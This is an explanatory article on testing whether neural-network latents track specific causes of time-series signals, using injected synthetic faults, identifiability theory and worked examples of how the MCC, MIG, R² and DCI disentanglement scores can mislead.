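# Validating Learned Factors with Injected Synthetic Anomalies

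## What it means for part of a network to track a factor

A neural network that reads a signal, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG, the electrical trace of the heart) or the output of a vibration sensor, turns it into a set of internal numbers and makes a prediction from them. Researchers often want different numbers to track different causes of the signal, such as heart rate and a loose electrode, so that a doctor or engineer can check which cause lay behind a prediction. They can test for this by injecting synthetic anomalies. The experimenter adds a known fault at a known place in an artificial signal and looks for the part of the network that reacts.

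*Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a network for medical signals using copies of a smooth signal of 1,000 time steps, made up of a slow wave, some random drift and a little noise. Some copies had a drop inserted, a stretch where the signal falls well below its normal course, as it might when a sensor fails. Others had a short burst of oscillation, and the rest were left clean. If one of a network's internal numbers jumps whenever a drop appears, that alone is far from enough to show that the network has discovered sensor failure as a cause and set aside a place for it.

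### The parts and the notation

A factor is one of the separate causes that generate the data. The phase of the slow wave is a factor, and so is the drop, which may be absent or present and can vary in depth and timing. A signal regime is a set of signals generated by the same procedure. The example has three regimes: clean signals, signals with drops, and signals with oscillations. What counts as a factor in natural data is less obvious. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) proposes that factors are things someone could change one at a time without changing the others. Injected faults meet that criterion easily because the experimenter controls them.

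A process g generates the signal x = g(s) from a list of factors s = (s₁, …, s_M). The encoder f is the part of the network that turns this signal into an internal code, z = f(x). Each latent z_j is one number or vector in that code. For the smooth signal, x has 1,000 entries and z might have eight. An injected fault changes x to x + a, where a is zero except at the times the experimenter chose. For example, a drop between steps 400 and 450 could be an a that equals −2 on those steps. The response of latent j is f_j(x + a) − f_j(x). Because the two inputs differ only in the fault, any response must be caused by the fault.

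*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that shift an engine sensor's readings, change their scale, add noise, replace some readings with zeros, or cap the high ones. We can still write a faulty reading as x + a, but a can depend on x. For example, when a fault caps the readings, a is zero for readings below the cap and negative for those above it.

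Some encoders divide the input among a fixed set of latent vectors called slots, or tokens in some papers. In an encoder with eight slots, one might end up carrying the drops and another the slow wave. An attention head can do the dividing. It gives each piece of the signal an attention weight, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted mix. If the piece containing the drop gets a weight of 0.7, most of the head's output comes from that piece. A classifier may then apply a second set of attention weights across the slots. The two sets are easy to confuse in a heatmap. Weights over the signal show where a slot's input came from, while weights over the slots show which slots the classifier used.

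A readout is a small model that researchers train on the latents to predict a label or a factor, such as a logistic regression that takes the eight latents and returns "drop" or "no drop". An ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what the model then does worse. For example, researchers might replace slot 2 with its average value and count how many drops the classifier now misses. If removing slot 2 harms only the detection of drops, and removing slot 5 harms only the detection of oscillations, the two results form a double dissociation.

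### Disentangled codes and identifiable factors

A code is disentangled when each factor has its own latent or group of latents, and entangled when the latents each mix several factors. If z₁ equals the depth of the drop and z₂ equals the strength of the oscillation, the code is disentangled, at least for these two factors. If z₁ is instead their sum and z₂ their difference, the code is entangled. A readout can still recover both factors perfectly by adding and subtracting the latents, so a good readout doesn't show whether a code is disentangled.

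Researchers have no agreed definition beyond this rough idea. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) separates three properties. A code is modular if each latent depends on at most one factor, compact if each factor takes up few latents (ideally one), and explicit if the factor's value can be fully recovered from the code. The paper also reports objections to compactness. For example, an angle stored as one number jumps at the full turn, whereas its sine and cosine, stored in two latents, change smoothly. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) adds that a latent should ignore nuisances, which are aspects of the input that are not factors. This requirement matters for noisy signals. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) calls disentanglement "complete" only when latents and true factors match one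 to one, and "partial" when the code falls between that and one where everything mixes.

*Representation Learning* (2012) distinguishes disentanglement from invariance. A network that estimates heart rate may do best by discarding information about drops, which makes its code invariant to them. A disentangled code keeps that information but represents it separately from heart rate.

Identifiability is a property of the data and assumptions, not of any one trained network. Factors are identifiable when the data and assumptions together determine them up to harmless changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives reordering and rescaling as typical such changes. If heart rate and sensor dropout are identifiable, every encoder that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data will separate them, though one encoder may store heart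 rate in z₂ as beats per minute and another in z₅ as beats per second. If they are not identifiable, an encoder that stores their sum and difference may fit the data as well as one that separates them.

### Five claims that share a vocabulary

"Slot 2 tracks drops" can mean at least five things, which papers often merge. Each needs its own observation.

1. Response: slot 2 responds to the drop. Its value changes when the experimenter adds a drop to an otherwise identical signal, by more than it varies among clean signals.
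2. Selectivity: slot 2 responds to drops and not to other faults. A drop moves it, while an oscillation of comparable strength leaves it roughly where it was.
3. Tracking: slot 2 follows the factor across strengths, places and combinations. Its value changes steadily as the drop deepens, and it still does so when the drop sits elsewhere or shares the signal with an oscillation.
4. Use: the model relies on slot 2. Removing or overwriting the slot changes the model's output about drops, by more than the same treatment of other slots does.
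5. Transfer: all this holds on real signals. The same slot behaves in the same way on recordings whose sensor dropouts somebody has confirmed by independent means.

Neuroscientists have argued over similar distinctions for decades, and their vocabulary helps here. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, measure the relation between a feature and a neural response with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about a variable. Mutual information, I, is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Written for a factor s_i and a latent z_j, their measures are:

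- sensitivity = I(s_i; z_j) / H(s_i), the share of the factor's variation that the latent reveals;
- specificity = I(s_i; z_j) / H(z_j), the share of the latent's variation that the factor explains;
- invariance to another factor s_k = 1 − I(s_k; z_j | s_i) / H(z_j | s_i), which falls when s_k still moves the latent after s_i is held fixed.

A slot can have a perfect hit rate for drops without responding specifically to drops. Suppose there are equal numbers of clean, drop and oscillation signals, and a slot switches on at any disturbance. It switches on for every drop, so an experiment that compared only drop signals with clean ones would make it look like a perfect drop detector. But when the slot is on, the signal is as likely to contain an oscillation as a drop, so its sensitivity to drops and its specificity are both about 0.27, and its invariance to oscillations is zero. Sensitivity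 in this sense differs from the true positive rate of a medical test, which would be 1 here.

These measures also depend on what the experimenter varied. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain response that seems to represent the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the study are red, the response may simply represent colour. Similarly, a drop in the smooth signal also lowers the average, so a latent that follows the average will react to every drop. As a precaution, *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) makes every injected shape sum to zero over the window, so the average doesn't change.

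Showing that a network uses a factor requires different evidence from showing that the factor can be decoded. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that an internal state can carry goal-relevant information in an easily decoded format and still have no effect on what the system does. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful readout is evidence that the information is decodable, but only an intervention is evidence that changing the component changes behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for activations to represent a property: they must correlate with it, the model must use them for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent it. For slot 2, the last condition would mean that if the "drop" value is written into it while the network reads a clean signal, the network acts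 as if there were a drop.

*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the sensor streams of industrial robots, includes a case where one of these claims holds and another fails. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, sensor readings as text and trained a readout on its internal activations. The faults in the data were staged by engineers on physical machines. The readout told faulty episodes from healthy ones with 83% accuracy. When asked directly, the model labeled every episode anomalous and was right 37% of the time, roughly the share of faulty episodes.

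The controls mostly rule out the idea that this result reflects an internal fault detector that the model fails to use. A readout on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, reached 84%, and a readout on plain statistics of the signal, such as each channel's mean and maximum, reached 83%. So the fault was already visible in the input, and training added nothing that the readout could detect. Identifying which of six faults had occurred was harder, with accuracy of 49% for the trained network and 52% for the untrained one, compared with 17% for guessing. The test sets were small (151 and 61 items) and the intervals wide, so these results show no measurable gain from training, but they don't show that training did harm. The model's poor answers also don't show that it ignores the fault information. Without an ablation, we can't rule out that it uses the information for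 something other than answering that question.

### Why researchers make the faults themselves

Testing slot 2 against sensor dropouts requires knowing when the dropouts happened, and recordings from working equipment seldom include that. Bassey, Bassey and Fakiyesi (2026), in *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field*, worked with nine years of daily readings from an offshore oil field that came with no fault log. They wrote rules to flag suspicious stretches and kept the 236 events of a kind that the field's engineering plan had predicted. They acknowledge that the rules use the same telemetry as the models, so a model that predicts the labels is partly relearning the rules. Their pressure data also contain natural dropouts. A zero meant that the gauge had recorded nothing, and the readings alone did not show whether a gap came from a well shutdown, a broken gauge or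 a failure in the data pipeline.

Breaking machines on purpose would supply the labels, but companies rarely allow destructive tests on expensive equipment, as *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025) notes. Public datasets are an uncertain substitute. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists several commonly used ones with problems such as mislabelled events and anomalies so obvious that detecting them proves little.

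The problem is harder in medicine, because even the clean signal is a matter of judgement. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *How Much Capacity Does EEG Denoising Need?*, discuss electroencephalograms (EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp), which eye movements and muscle tension contaminate. "Clean" EEG is whatever remains after someone's quality control and preprocessing, and clinical recordings with real artifacts generally have no clean counterpart. Experts can label the artifacts by hand, but this is slow and, according to Akama, Connelly and colleagues (2025), in *SSDLabeler*, cannot cover the diversity of real EEG.

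An injected fault removes much of this uncertainty. *MATERO-RCA* (2026), a study of tracing industrial faults to their causes, pairs each faulty run with a clean one that has the same commands, starting conditions and random draws, so the fault is the only difference. The experimenter can also set the strength of an injected anomaly. The standard EEG benchmark that Bindra and Panwar used mixes a recorded artifact a into a clean segment x as x + λa, with λ = √(P_x / (P_a · 10^(r/10))), where P_x and P_a are the average powers of x and a, and r is the chosen signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At r = 0 the artifact is as powerful as the brain signal, and at r = −7, the benchmark's harshest setting, it is about five times as powerful.

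Where a fault enters matters as much as how strong it is. *MATERO-RCA* distinguishes faults that change only the recorded signal, g(s) + a, from faults that change the underlying state of the machine, g(s′), and so affect everything downstream. A loose electrode and a long pause between heartbeats can both flatten a stretch of an ECG, but only the pause involves a change in the heart. *SMKC* (2026) injects spikes into both the hidden factors and the observed channels, and chooses the channels in each window so that every labelled anomaly leaves a visible trace. Without this selection, a slot could fail the test for not responding to a fault that never reached the signal.

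The experimenter knows what the fault is, but not what the network does with it. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) note in *CENDRe* that there is no direct ground truth on what a network relies on, so they mark the exact positions of the class-defining patterns in synthetic signals and assume that a network trained on those signals relies on them. That is reasonable when the patterns are the only thing separating the classes, but it is still an assumption about what the network uses. Bassey and colleagues cite surveys that warn of a further problem, that results on clean or deliberately induced faults carry over poorly to messy real deployments.

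## What theory says an injected fault can show

A researcher can't replace fault injection just by checking that the eight latents of a trained network vary independently of one another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence doesn't show that each latent follows its own cause unless one makes further assumptions about both the model and the data.

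### Independent latents can still be entangled

Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors with continuous values. For any such factors s, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions h that make every output depend on every factor but leave h(s) with the same joint distribution as s. A generator that first undoes h and then applies g turns h(s) into the same signals that g makes from s. So no one can tell from the signals alone whether s or h(s) are the true factors, yet an encoder that is perfectly disentangled with respect to one is completely entangled with respect to the other.

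Two Gaussian factors are enough to see this. Let s₁ be the depth of a drop and s₂ the strength of an oscillation, independent of each other and rescaled to mean zero and variance one. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

Each latent has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var s₂ − Var s₁)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The statistics of z₁ and z₂ therefore cannot distinguish them from the true factors. If the experimenter deepens the drop by one unit and leaves the oscillation unchanged, z₁ rises by 1/√2, about 0.71, and z₂ falls by the same amount. In a disentangled code, only one latent would move, by a full unit.

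Knowledge of the factors exposes the rotation here, more than intervening does. Someone with a list of the true drop depths could detect the rotation by computing their correlations with the two latents, which are 0.71 and −0.71. Intervening becomes essential when the factors are correlated in the data. If oscillations mostly occur in signals with drops, a latent that holds only the depth of the drop will correlate with oscillations too, and only changing one fault at a time will show that the latent does not respond to oscillations.

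Gaussian factors are convenient because rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The same approach works for other continuous factors if one transforms each to a Gaussian before rotating and undoes the transformation afterward. The theorem doesn't cover on/off factors, such as whether a drop is present, but they have a similar problem. If a drop and an oscillation are independent and each is present half the time, the pair "exactly one fault is present" and "the oscillation is present" has the same joint distribution as the original pair.

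So a training penalty that keeps latents uncorrelated, or the vectors in different slots orthogonal, can't by itself guarantee a disentangled code. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets and found that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the factors. They leave open the possibility that a method could learn a disentangled code by exploiting structure in real data, but they ask researchers to state which structure they rely on.

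### Consistency and restrictiveness

"A drop moves slot 2 and nothing else does" combines two claims. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, gave them separate names. In the form that suits an encoder under test, with z_i as the latent that supposedly holds factor s_i:

- Consistency: when s_i stays fixed and the other factors change, z_i doesn't change. In symbols, E‖f_i(g(s_i, s_rest)) − f_i(g(s_i, s′_rest))‖² = 0.
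- Restrictiveness: when only s_i changes, the other latents don't change. In symbols, E‖f_rest(g(s_i, s_rest)) − f_rest(g(s′_i, s_rest))‖² = 0.

Here s_rest and s′_rest are two separate draws of the other factors, and f_rest gives the latents other than z_i. A latent disentangles its factor when both properties hold. Suppose z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = s₁ + s₂. Changing the oscillation never changes z₁, so z₁ is consistent with the drop. But changing the drop also changes z₂, so restrictiveness fails, which an experimenter who watched only z₁ would miss.

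Shu and colleagues also worked out how the properties combine. Consistency for one group of factors is equivalent to restrictiveness for the remaining factors. If consistency holds for factors 1 and 2 as a group and for factors 2 and 3 as a group, it holds for factor 2 alone. If it holds for every factor individually, the whole code is disentangled. These rules assume that there are as many latents as factors and that the signal determines every factor exactly.

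An experimenter can check both properties without knowing any factor's numerical value, because the check needs only pairs of signals that share the right factors, and injection produces such pairs. The definitions depend on which combinations of factors the data contain. Shu and colleagues redraw the changing factors from the values that occur alongside the fixed ones, so a combination that never occurs can't violate either property.

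### The interventional robustness score

Real encoders rarely satisfy either property exactly, so researchers measure how badly a latent fails. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) base their score on the largest disturbance that the other factors can cause in the latent. They write do(s_i = v) for an intervention that sets factor i to v, regardless of what usually accompanies that value in the data.

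For latent j and factor i, they start with the average of z_j when s_i is set to v. They then also set all the other factors, to u, and measure how far the latent moves:

D(v, u) = |E[z_j | do(s_i = v)] − E[z_j | do(s_i = v, s_rest = u)]|.

Next they take the largest D over all choices of u, which is the worst the other factors can do while s_i stays at v. They average this worst case over the values v in proportion to how often each occurs. Finally they divide by the largest distance that z_j can move from its overall average when every factor is free, and subtract the result from one:

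IRS = 1 − E_v[max_u D(v, u)] / max_w |E[z_j] − E[z_j | do(s = w)]|,

where w runs over the settings of all the factors together. A score of 1 means that the other factors never disturb the latent once s_i is fixed, and 0 means that fixing s_i gives no protection. To score a latent for disentanglement, Suter and colleagues compute the IRS against each factor in turn and keep the highest value.

The rotated code scores 0.5 if the depth and the strength each take only the values −1 and +1, equally often. With s₁ fixed at +1, z₁ averages 0.71, and changing s₂ moves it to 1.41 or 0, a deviation of 0.71 either way. The deviation is the same when s₁ = −1. Across all settings, z₁ averages 0 and deviates from that by at most 1.41, so the score is 1 − 0.71/1.41 = 0.5 for either factor. With true Gaussian factors, both deviations would be unbounded, so the score needs a limited range of values.

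Using the worst case makes the score sensitive to disturbances that averages hide. Suter and colleagues examined 50 latents from five models of simple shapes that varied in size, orientation and position. One latent followed size almost linearly and ranked in the top third on a mutual-information score and the top 18% on one based on feature importance (the approach behind the DCI score). It was in the bottom 4% for robustness, however, because changing the shape's position or orientation could shift it considerably. Using the worst case also makes the score depend on which extreme values the experimenter includes. The score measures how well a latent is protected from other factors, not how strongly it responds to its own, so a latent that barely responds to any factor needs separate treatment. Suter and colleagues give such latents little weight when they average over a model. The score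 is still used: *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models by four metrics, of which the IRS is the interventional one.

### Two faults in one signal

All of these checks can give a clean result on a code that is badly wrong, if the experimenter injects only one fault at a time. Let s₁ be 1 when a drop is present and 0 otherwise, let s₂ do the same for an oscillation, and suppose the encoder computes

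z₁ = s₁(1 − s₂) and z₂ = s₂(1 − s₁).

| Signal | s₁ | s₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oscillation only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop and oscillation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the code looks ideal because each fault moves only its own latent, by a full unit. In the last row, the signal contains both faults but has the same code as a clean signal.

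This breaks both consistency and restrictiveness. When the drop is present, switching the oscillation on changes z₁ from 1 to 0, so z₁ isn't consistent with the drop. The same comparison shows that changing the oscillation moves a latent other than its own, so restrictiveness fails for the oscillation. Swapping the two faults shows that consistency also fails for the oscillation and restrictiveness for the drop. All these comparisons use the last row, which is missing from data with at most one fault per signal. On such data, both properties hold exactly and the estimated IRS is 1. If the faults are independent and each is present half the time, the IRS of z₁ is 2/3 whether it is computed against the drop or the oscillation, so this score wouldn't show which fault z₁ follows even if the data contained every combination.

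The two-fault code also loses information, so no readout can tell a signal with both faults from a clean one. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) treats modularity and informativeness as separate requirements. An informative code never represents two different combinations of factors the same way. The rotated code meets this requirement and fails only modularity, while the two-fault code fails both.

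A network could plausibly end up like this. If its training data come in three mutually exclusive classes (clean, drop and oscillation), nothing in training constrains its response to a signal with both. The remedy is to inject faults a and b separately and together and to compute the interaction for each latent:

f_j(x + a + b) − f_j(x + a) − f_j(x + b) + f_j(x).

If latent j follows only one of the faults, the interaction is zero. In the example it is −1 for both latents. A zero interaction doesn't prove that a latent follows only one fault, since the rotated code has one too, so the single-fault tests are still needed alongside the combined test. The two faults should also be in different parts of the signal. A dropout that replaces readings with zeros erases any oscillation beneath it, and then no encoder could represent both.

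The number of signal regimes needed to cover every combination of faults grows quickly. Six on/off faults give seven regimes if no signal has more than one fault, and 64 if faults can occur in any combination. Testing every pair adds only 15 to the seven, but it would miss the error in a latent such as z₁ = s₁(1 − s₂s₃), which differs from s₁ only when all three faults occur together.

### How many interventions the theorems require

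Identifiability theorems quantify a different gap, the one left by factors that nobody varies. They typically consider an encoder trained on several signal regimes, called environments. In each environment, somebody has intervened on one or more factors, while the process g that turns factors into signals stays the same. The theorems state how many environments are enough to guarantee that the encoder recovers the true factors.

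*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) covers the case in which the factors influence one another linearly and the signal is a linear mixture of them. It proves that d interventions, one on each of d factors, are enough to identify the factors when combined with data from without any intervention. Each intervention must cut its factor off from its usual causes. In the worst case, d interventions are also necessary. The paper gives an example with two factors, where s₁ = −s₂ + noise, and a two-channel signal, x₁ = −2s₁ + 2s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ − s₂. The only intervention reduces the variance of s₂ to a quarter. The signal is the same, with or without the intervention, if the first factor is instead s₁ + s₂, which is independent of s₂, and the mixture is x₁ = −2(s₁ + s₂) + 4s₂ and x₂ = 2(s₁ + s₂) − 3s₂. Both models contain s₂, the factor intervened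 on, but the data cannot determine whether the other factor is s₁ or s₁ + s₂.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) also requires one intervention per factor when signals depend on the factors through a polynomial, but here the intervention holds the factor at a constant value. With a polynomial decoder, an encoder that allows perfect reconstruction can only produce linear mixes of the true factors, plus a constant. Training then requires one latent to stay constant in the regime where s_i is constant. The other factors still vary freely in that regime, so the latent must give them zero weight. It therefore equals s_i up to a shift and a change of scale. The result covers only the factors that are held constant in some regime. More general smooth mixtures require many regimes per factor, each with a different constant, and even then recovery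 is approximate.

The requirements are stricter for general nonlinear mixtures. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that one intervention per factor suffices when there are two factors. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) report in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* that, with more than two, the closest existing guarantees require a matched pair of interventions on every factor.

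Changing several factors at once can reduce the number of regimes needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, showed that in the linear case this number need only grow with the logarithm of d, even if nobody knows which factors each intervention changed. For every pair of factors, one regime must change the first and not the second, and another must do the reverse. Two regimes can meet that condition for at most two factors, four regimes for up to six, and five for up to ten. The result also requires a change in noise levels that affects each factor to a different degree. For interventions that fix values, *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) gives a simpler count of 2⌈log₂ d⌉, which is six for either six or eight factors. It also proves that the same number may fail if the interventions only change how the factors are distributed.

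| Setting | Regimes with interventions | Six factors | Eight factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one factor at a time (Squires and colleagues) | d | 6 | 8 |
| Polynomial, one factor held constant at a time (Ahuja and colleagues) | d | 6 | 8 |
| Linear, several factors at a time (Lee and colleagues) | order of log d | at least 4 | at least 5 |
| General nonlinear, matched pairs (as described by Acartürk and colleagues) | 2d | 12 | 16 |

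Exceptions to these counts have their own conditions. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) covers linear systems with feedback loops, where d − 1 interventions suffice only if the one untouched factor directly drives all the others, and d − 2 are too few. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) needs neither single-factor nor paired interventions, but it recovers each factor only up to mixing with some of its neighbours in the causal graph.

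Even the required number of interventions doesn't guarantee a valid causal model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which single-factor interventions identify the factors up to reordering and scaling, but the recovered causal model fails a formal test of whether it represents interventions correctly.

### Two fault types and eight slots

An experiment with clean, drop and oscillation signals has two regimes with interventions, which is fewer than every entry in the table, whether the network has six slots or eight. However, the numbers in the theorems depend on how many factors generate the data, which may differ from the number of slots. A network with eight slots may receive signals with four factors or with twenty. Two fault types also needn't mean two factors, since a drop has a depth, a width and a position. If every drop in the test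 has the same shape and position, the experimenter has varied only whether a drop is present.

Injection also has an advantage over the regimes in the theorems, because each injected fault comes with a matching clean signal. Squires and colleagues assume unpaired data, in which the clean and altered signals come from different runs. With matching signals, the experimenter doesn't have to infer the factors for the two faults from distributions. They can directly measure how each of the eight slots responds to the faults, separately and together, and don't need a theorem to interpret the measurement.

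Suppose drops move only slot 2, oscillations move only slot 5, and the interaction is zero. The experimenter can then state that the code separates these two faults over the strengths and positions tested. Slot 2 might still respond to a third kind of fault, or to the phase of the slow wave, because its selectivity has been measured only against oscillations. The six slots that respond to neither fault might hold the wave and the drift, duplicate one another, or hold nothing. The same uncertainty applies to the four silent slots in a six-slot network.

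Acartürk and colleagues make this limit precise for interventions that reach only some of the factors, which they call the active block. An encoder can recover the block as a whole, free of influence from outside it, if no factor outside the block causes a factor inside it and the interventions jointly push the block in as many independent directions as it has factors. The factors inside the block may still be mixed with one another, like the rotated pair. The remaining latents can carry whatever the decoder needs to reconstruct the signal. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) proves a related result for methods that look for latents that stay the same across regimes. Without further assumptions, such as independence, these methods can't in general identify the latents that no such invariance covers.

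These guarantees also require the training procedure to use the interventions. Acartürk and colleagues tested how much this matters with videos of a simulated robot arm with six moving joints, under conditions that did not meet all of their theorem's assumptions. They gave the encoder 32 latents and designated six of them to hold the joint angles. When training penalised intervention effects outside those six, the six latents explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, and all 32 together explained 67%. When they trained the encoder only to reconstruct its input, the 32 latents explained 77%, but the designated six explained 23%. Both encoders captured information about the joint angles, but only the one trained with the penalty concentrated it in the designated latents. A network tested with injected faults only after training is like the reconstruction-only encoder, because its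 training did not use the interventions. Any separation the test finds came from the architecture, the training objective or chance, and identifiability theorems of this kind do not guarantee it.

Testing two faults can refute a claim much more easily than it can establish one. If the drop and the oscillation both move slot 2 and slot 5, as in the rotated code, then the code doesn't give each of these faults its own slot, however many other factors remain untested. Supporting a claim about all eight slots requires testing more factors. Synthetic signals make some of these tests easy, because the experimenter also wrote the recipe for the clean signal and can change the phase of the wave, the amount of drift and the noise level one at a time, as with the faults.

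## Statistical disentanglement scores and their failures

Most researchers test whether a code is disentangled by computing a score from a dataset, not by changing factors one at a time. Nearly all the common scores compare the latents for a set of signals with the true factor values for the same signals, so they require knowing the factors, just as injecting a fault does. Carbonneau and colleagues limited their survey to scores of this kind because very few others exist. Researchers therefore often compute the scores on synthetic data rather than natural recordings. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, generates datasets to fit its theorems and then checks the theorems with two of the scores below.

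The two methods differ in how they treat the other factors. A disentanglement score summarises how latents and factors depend on each other across a whole dataset, where all the factors usually vary at once. An injection test changes one thing in the signal, leaves the rest as it was, and measures the response.

### Four scores for one code

Take three factors: the depth of a drop (s₁), the strength of an oscillation (s₂) and the amount of drift (s₃). Each is either low (−1) or high (+1), equally often and independently of the others. Suppose the encoder computes

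z₁ = s₁, z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₃ = s₃.

Only z₂ mixes two factors. The correlations between factors and latents are:

| Factor | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop depth | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Oscillation strength | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Drift | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can be computed from this table. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for methods that recover hidden causes, defines it as the average absolute correlation over the factors after each is paired with a different latent so that the sum of the absolute correlations is as large as possible. The best pairing here is the diagonal, so MCC = (1 + 0.71 + 1)/3 = 0.90.

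The mutual information gap (MIG) for a factor is its highest mutual information with any latent minus its second highest, divided by the factor's entropy, which is one bit here. Drop depth shares one bit with z₁. It shares half a bit with z₂, because z₂ determines both drop depth and the oscillation when they agree, but is zero and determines neither when they differ. The gap for drop depth is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the oscillation it is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and for drift it is 1. The average is 0.67.

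Continuous factors complicate this, because one usually has to bin their values first, and the result depends on the bin width. MIG also penalises duplicate latents. Carbonneau and colleagues found that it gives zero when two or four identical latents encode each factor, even though no latent mixes factors.

The third score is the R² of a readout trained to predict each factor from all the latents. R² is the share of the factor's variance that the readout predicts on held-out signals. Here s₂ = √2·z₂ − z₁, so a linear readout recovers all three factors and R² is 1. R² would also be 1 for the rotated code of the previous section, or for any other invertible linear mixture of the factors.

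DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three separate scores that correspond to the modular, compact and explicit properties. Researchers mostly quote the disentanglement part. One trains a readout for each factor and notes how important each latent is to it. With a linear readout, the importance is the size of the latent's weight:

| Latent | Drop depth | Oscillation strength | Drift | Score of the latent | Share of all importance |
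|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| z₂ | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |

A latent's score is 1 − H(p)/log M, where p is its row of importances divided by the row's sum, H is the entropy and M is the number of factors. For z₁ the proportions are ½, ½ and 0, so the score is 1 − log 2/log 3 = 0.37. The code's score is the average of the latent scores, weighted by each latent's share of the total importance, which comes to 0.71.

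So one code scores 0.90, 0.67, 1 and 0.71. The overall DCI value is reasonable, but the scores for the individual latents are reversed, with a perfect score for z₂, which mixes two factors, and 0.37 for z₁, which encodes only one. The readout for the oscillation has to subtract z₁ to remove the drop from z₂, so z₁ becomes important for both factors. Importance describes how a readout uses a latent, which can differ from what makes the latent change. Raising the drop depth from low to high moves z₁ by 2 and z₂ by 1.41, while strengthening the oscillation moves only z₂, so these two changes are enough to identify z₂ as the mixed latent. A random forest, the other common choice of readout, would distribute the importance differently.

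In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) constructed two more importance tables for which DCI gives misleading scores. In one, each of 11 latents has importance 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. The latents clearly specialise, yet the score is only 0.6, because entropy rises when the leftover importance is spread evenly. The other table has two latents and two factors. The first latent has importances of 1 and 0, and the second has 0.01 and 0.09. The second latent is nearly useless, but the score is still 0.957 because that latent holds so little of the total importance.

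### Interventions inside the scores

Carbonneau and colleagues divide the scores into three families. Predictor-based scores, such as DCI, train a model to predict factors from latents. Information-based scores, such as MIG, estimate mutual information. Intervention-based scores, such as the interventional robustness score described earlier, compare the latents of signals that share the value of one or more factors. Their survey does not include MCC.

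One family of disentanglement scores is intervention-based, so intervening is not unique to injections. Z-diff, for instance, is computed by picking a factor at random, collecting many pairs of signals with the same value of that factor, and averaging the absolute difference between the two signals' latents over these pairs. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from such averages, and its accuracy is the score. Z-max variance is very close to an injection because it holds every factor but one constant and identifies the latent that varies most.

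A fixed dataset has too few signals for such comparisons. Carbonneau and colleagues used eight factors with ten possible values each. Holding seven constant requires signals that share one of ten million combinations of values, and even 100,000 samples gave an unreliable estimate. Generating signals with the required factor values avoids this shortage.

A controlled comparison is also of little use if the score discards most of the result. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code in which every latent was an equal mixture of two factors, and it received a perfect Z-diff score. Each factor affected its own pair of latents, so the classifier could always identify which factor the signals shared. An experimenter looking at the individual responses would have seen two latents move for every factor.

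### Stress tests with constructed encoders

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores more systematically. They first reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors. MCC was the most common score. Twenty-five papers relied on it, while nine relied on R², two on DCI and none on MIG. They then measured how these scores behave when the right answer is known. They drew factor values at random and computed the latents from them with a formula instead of training encoders, so training could not cause a misleading score. Most of the tests used five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds.

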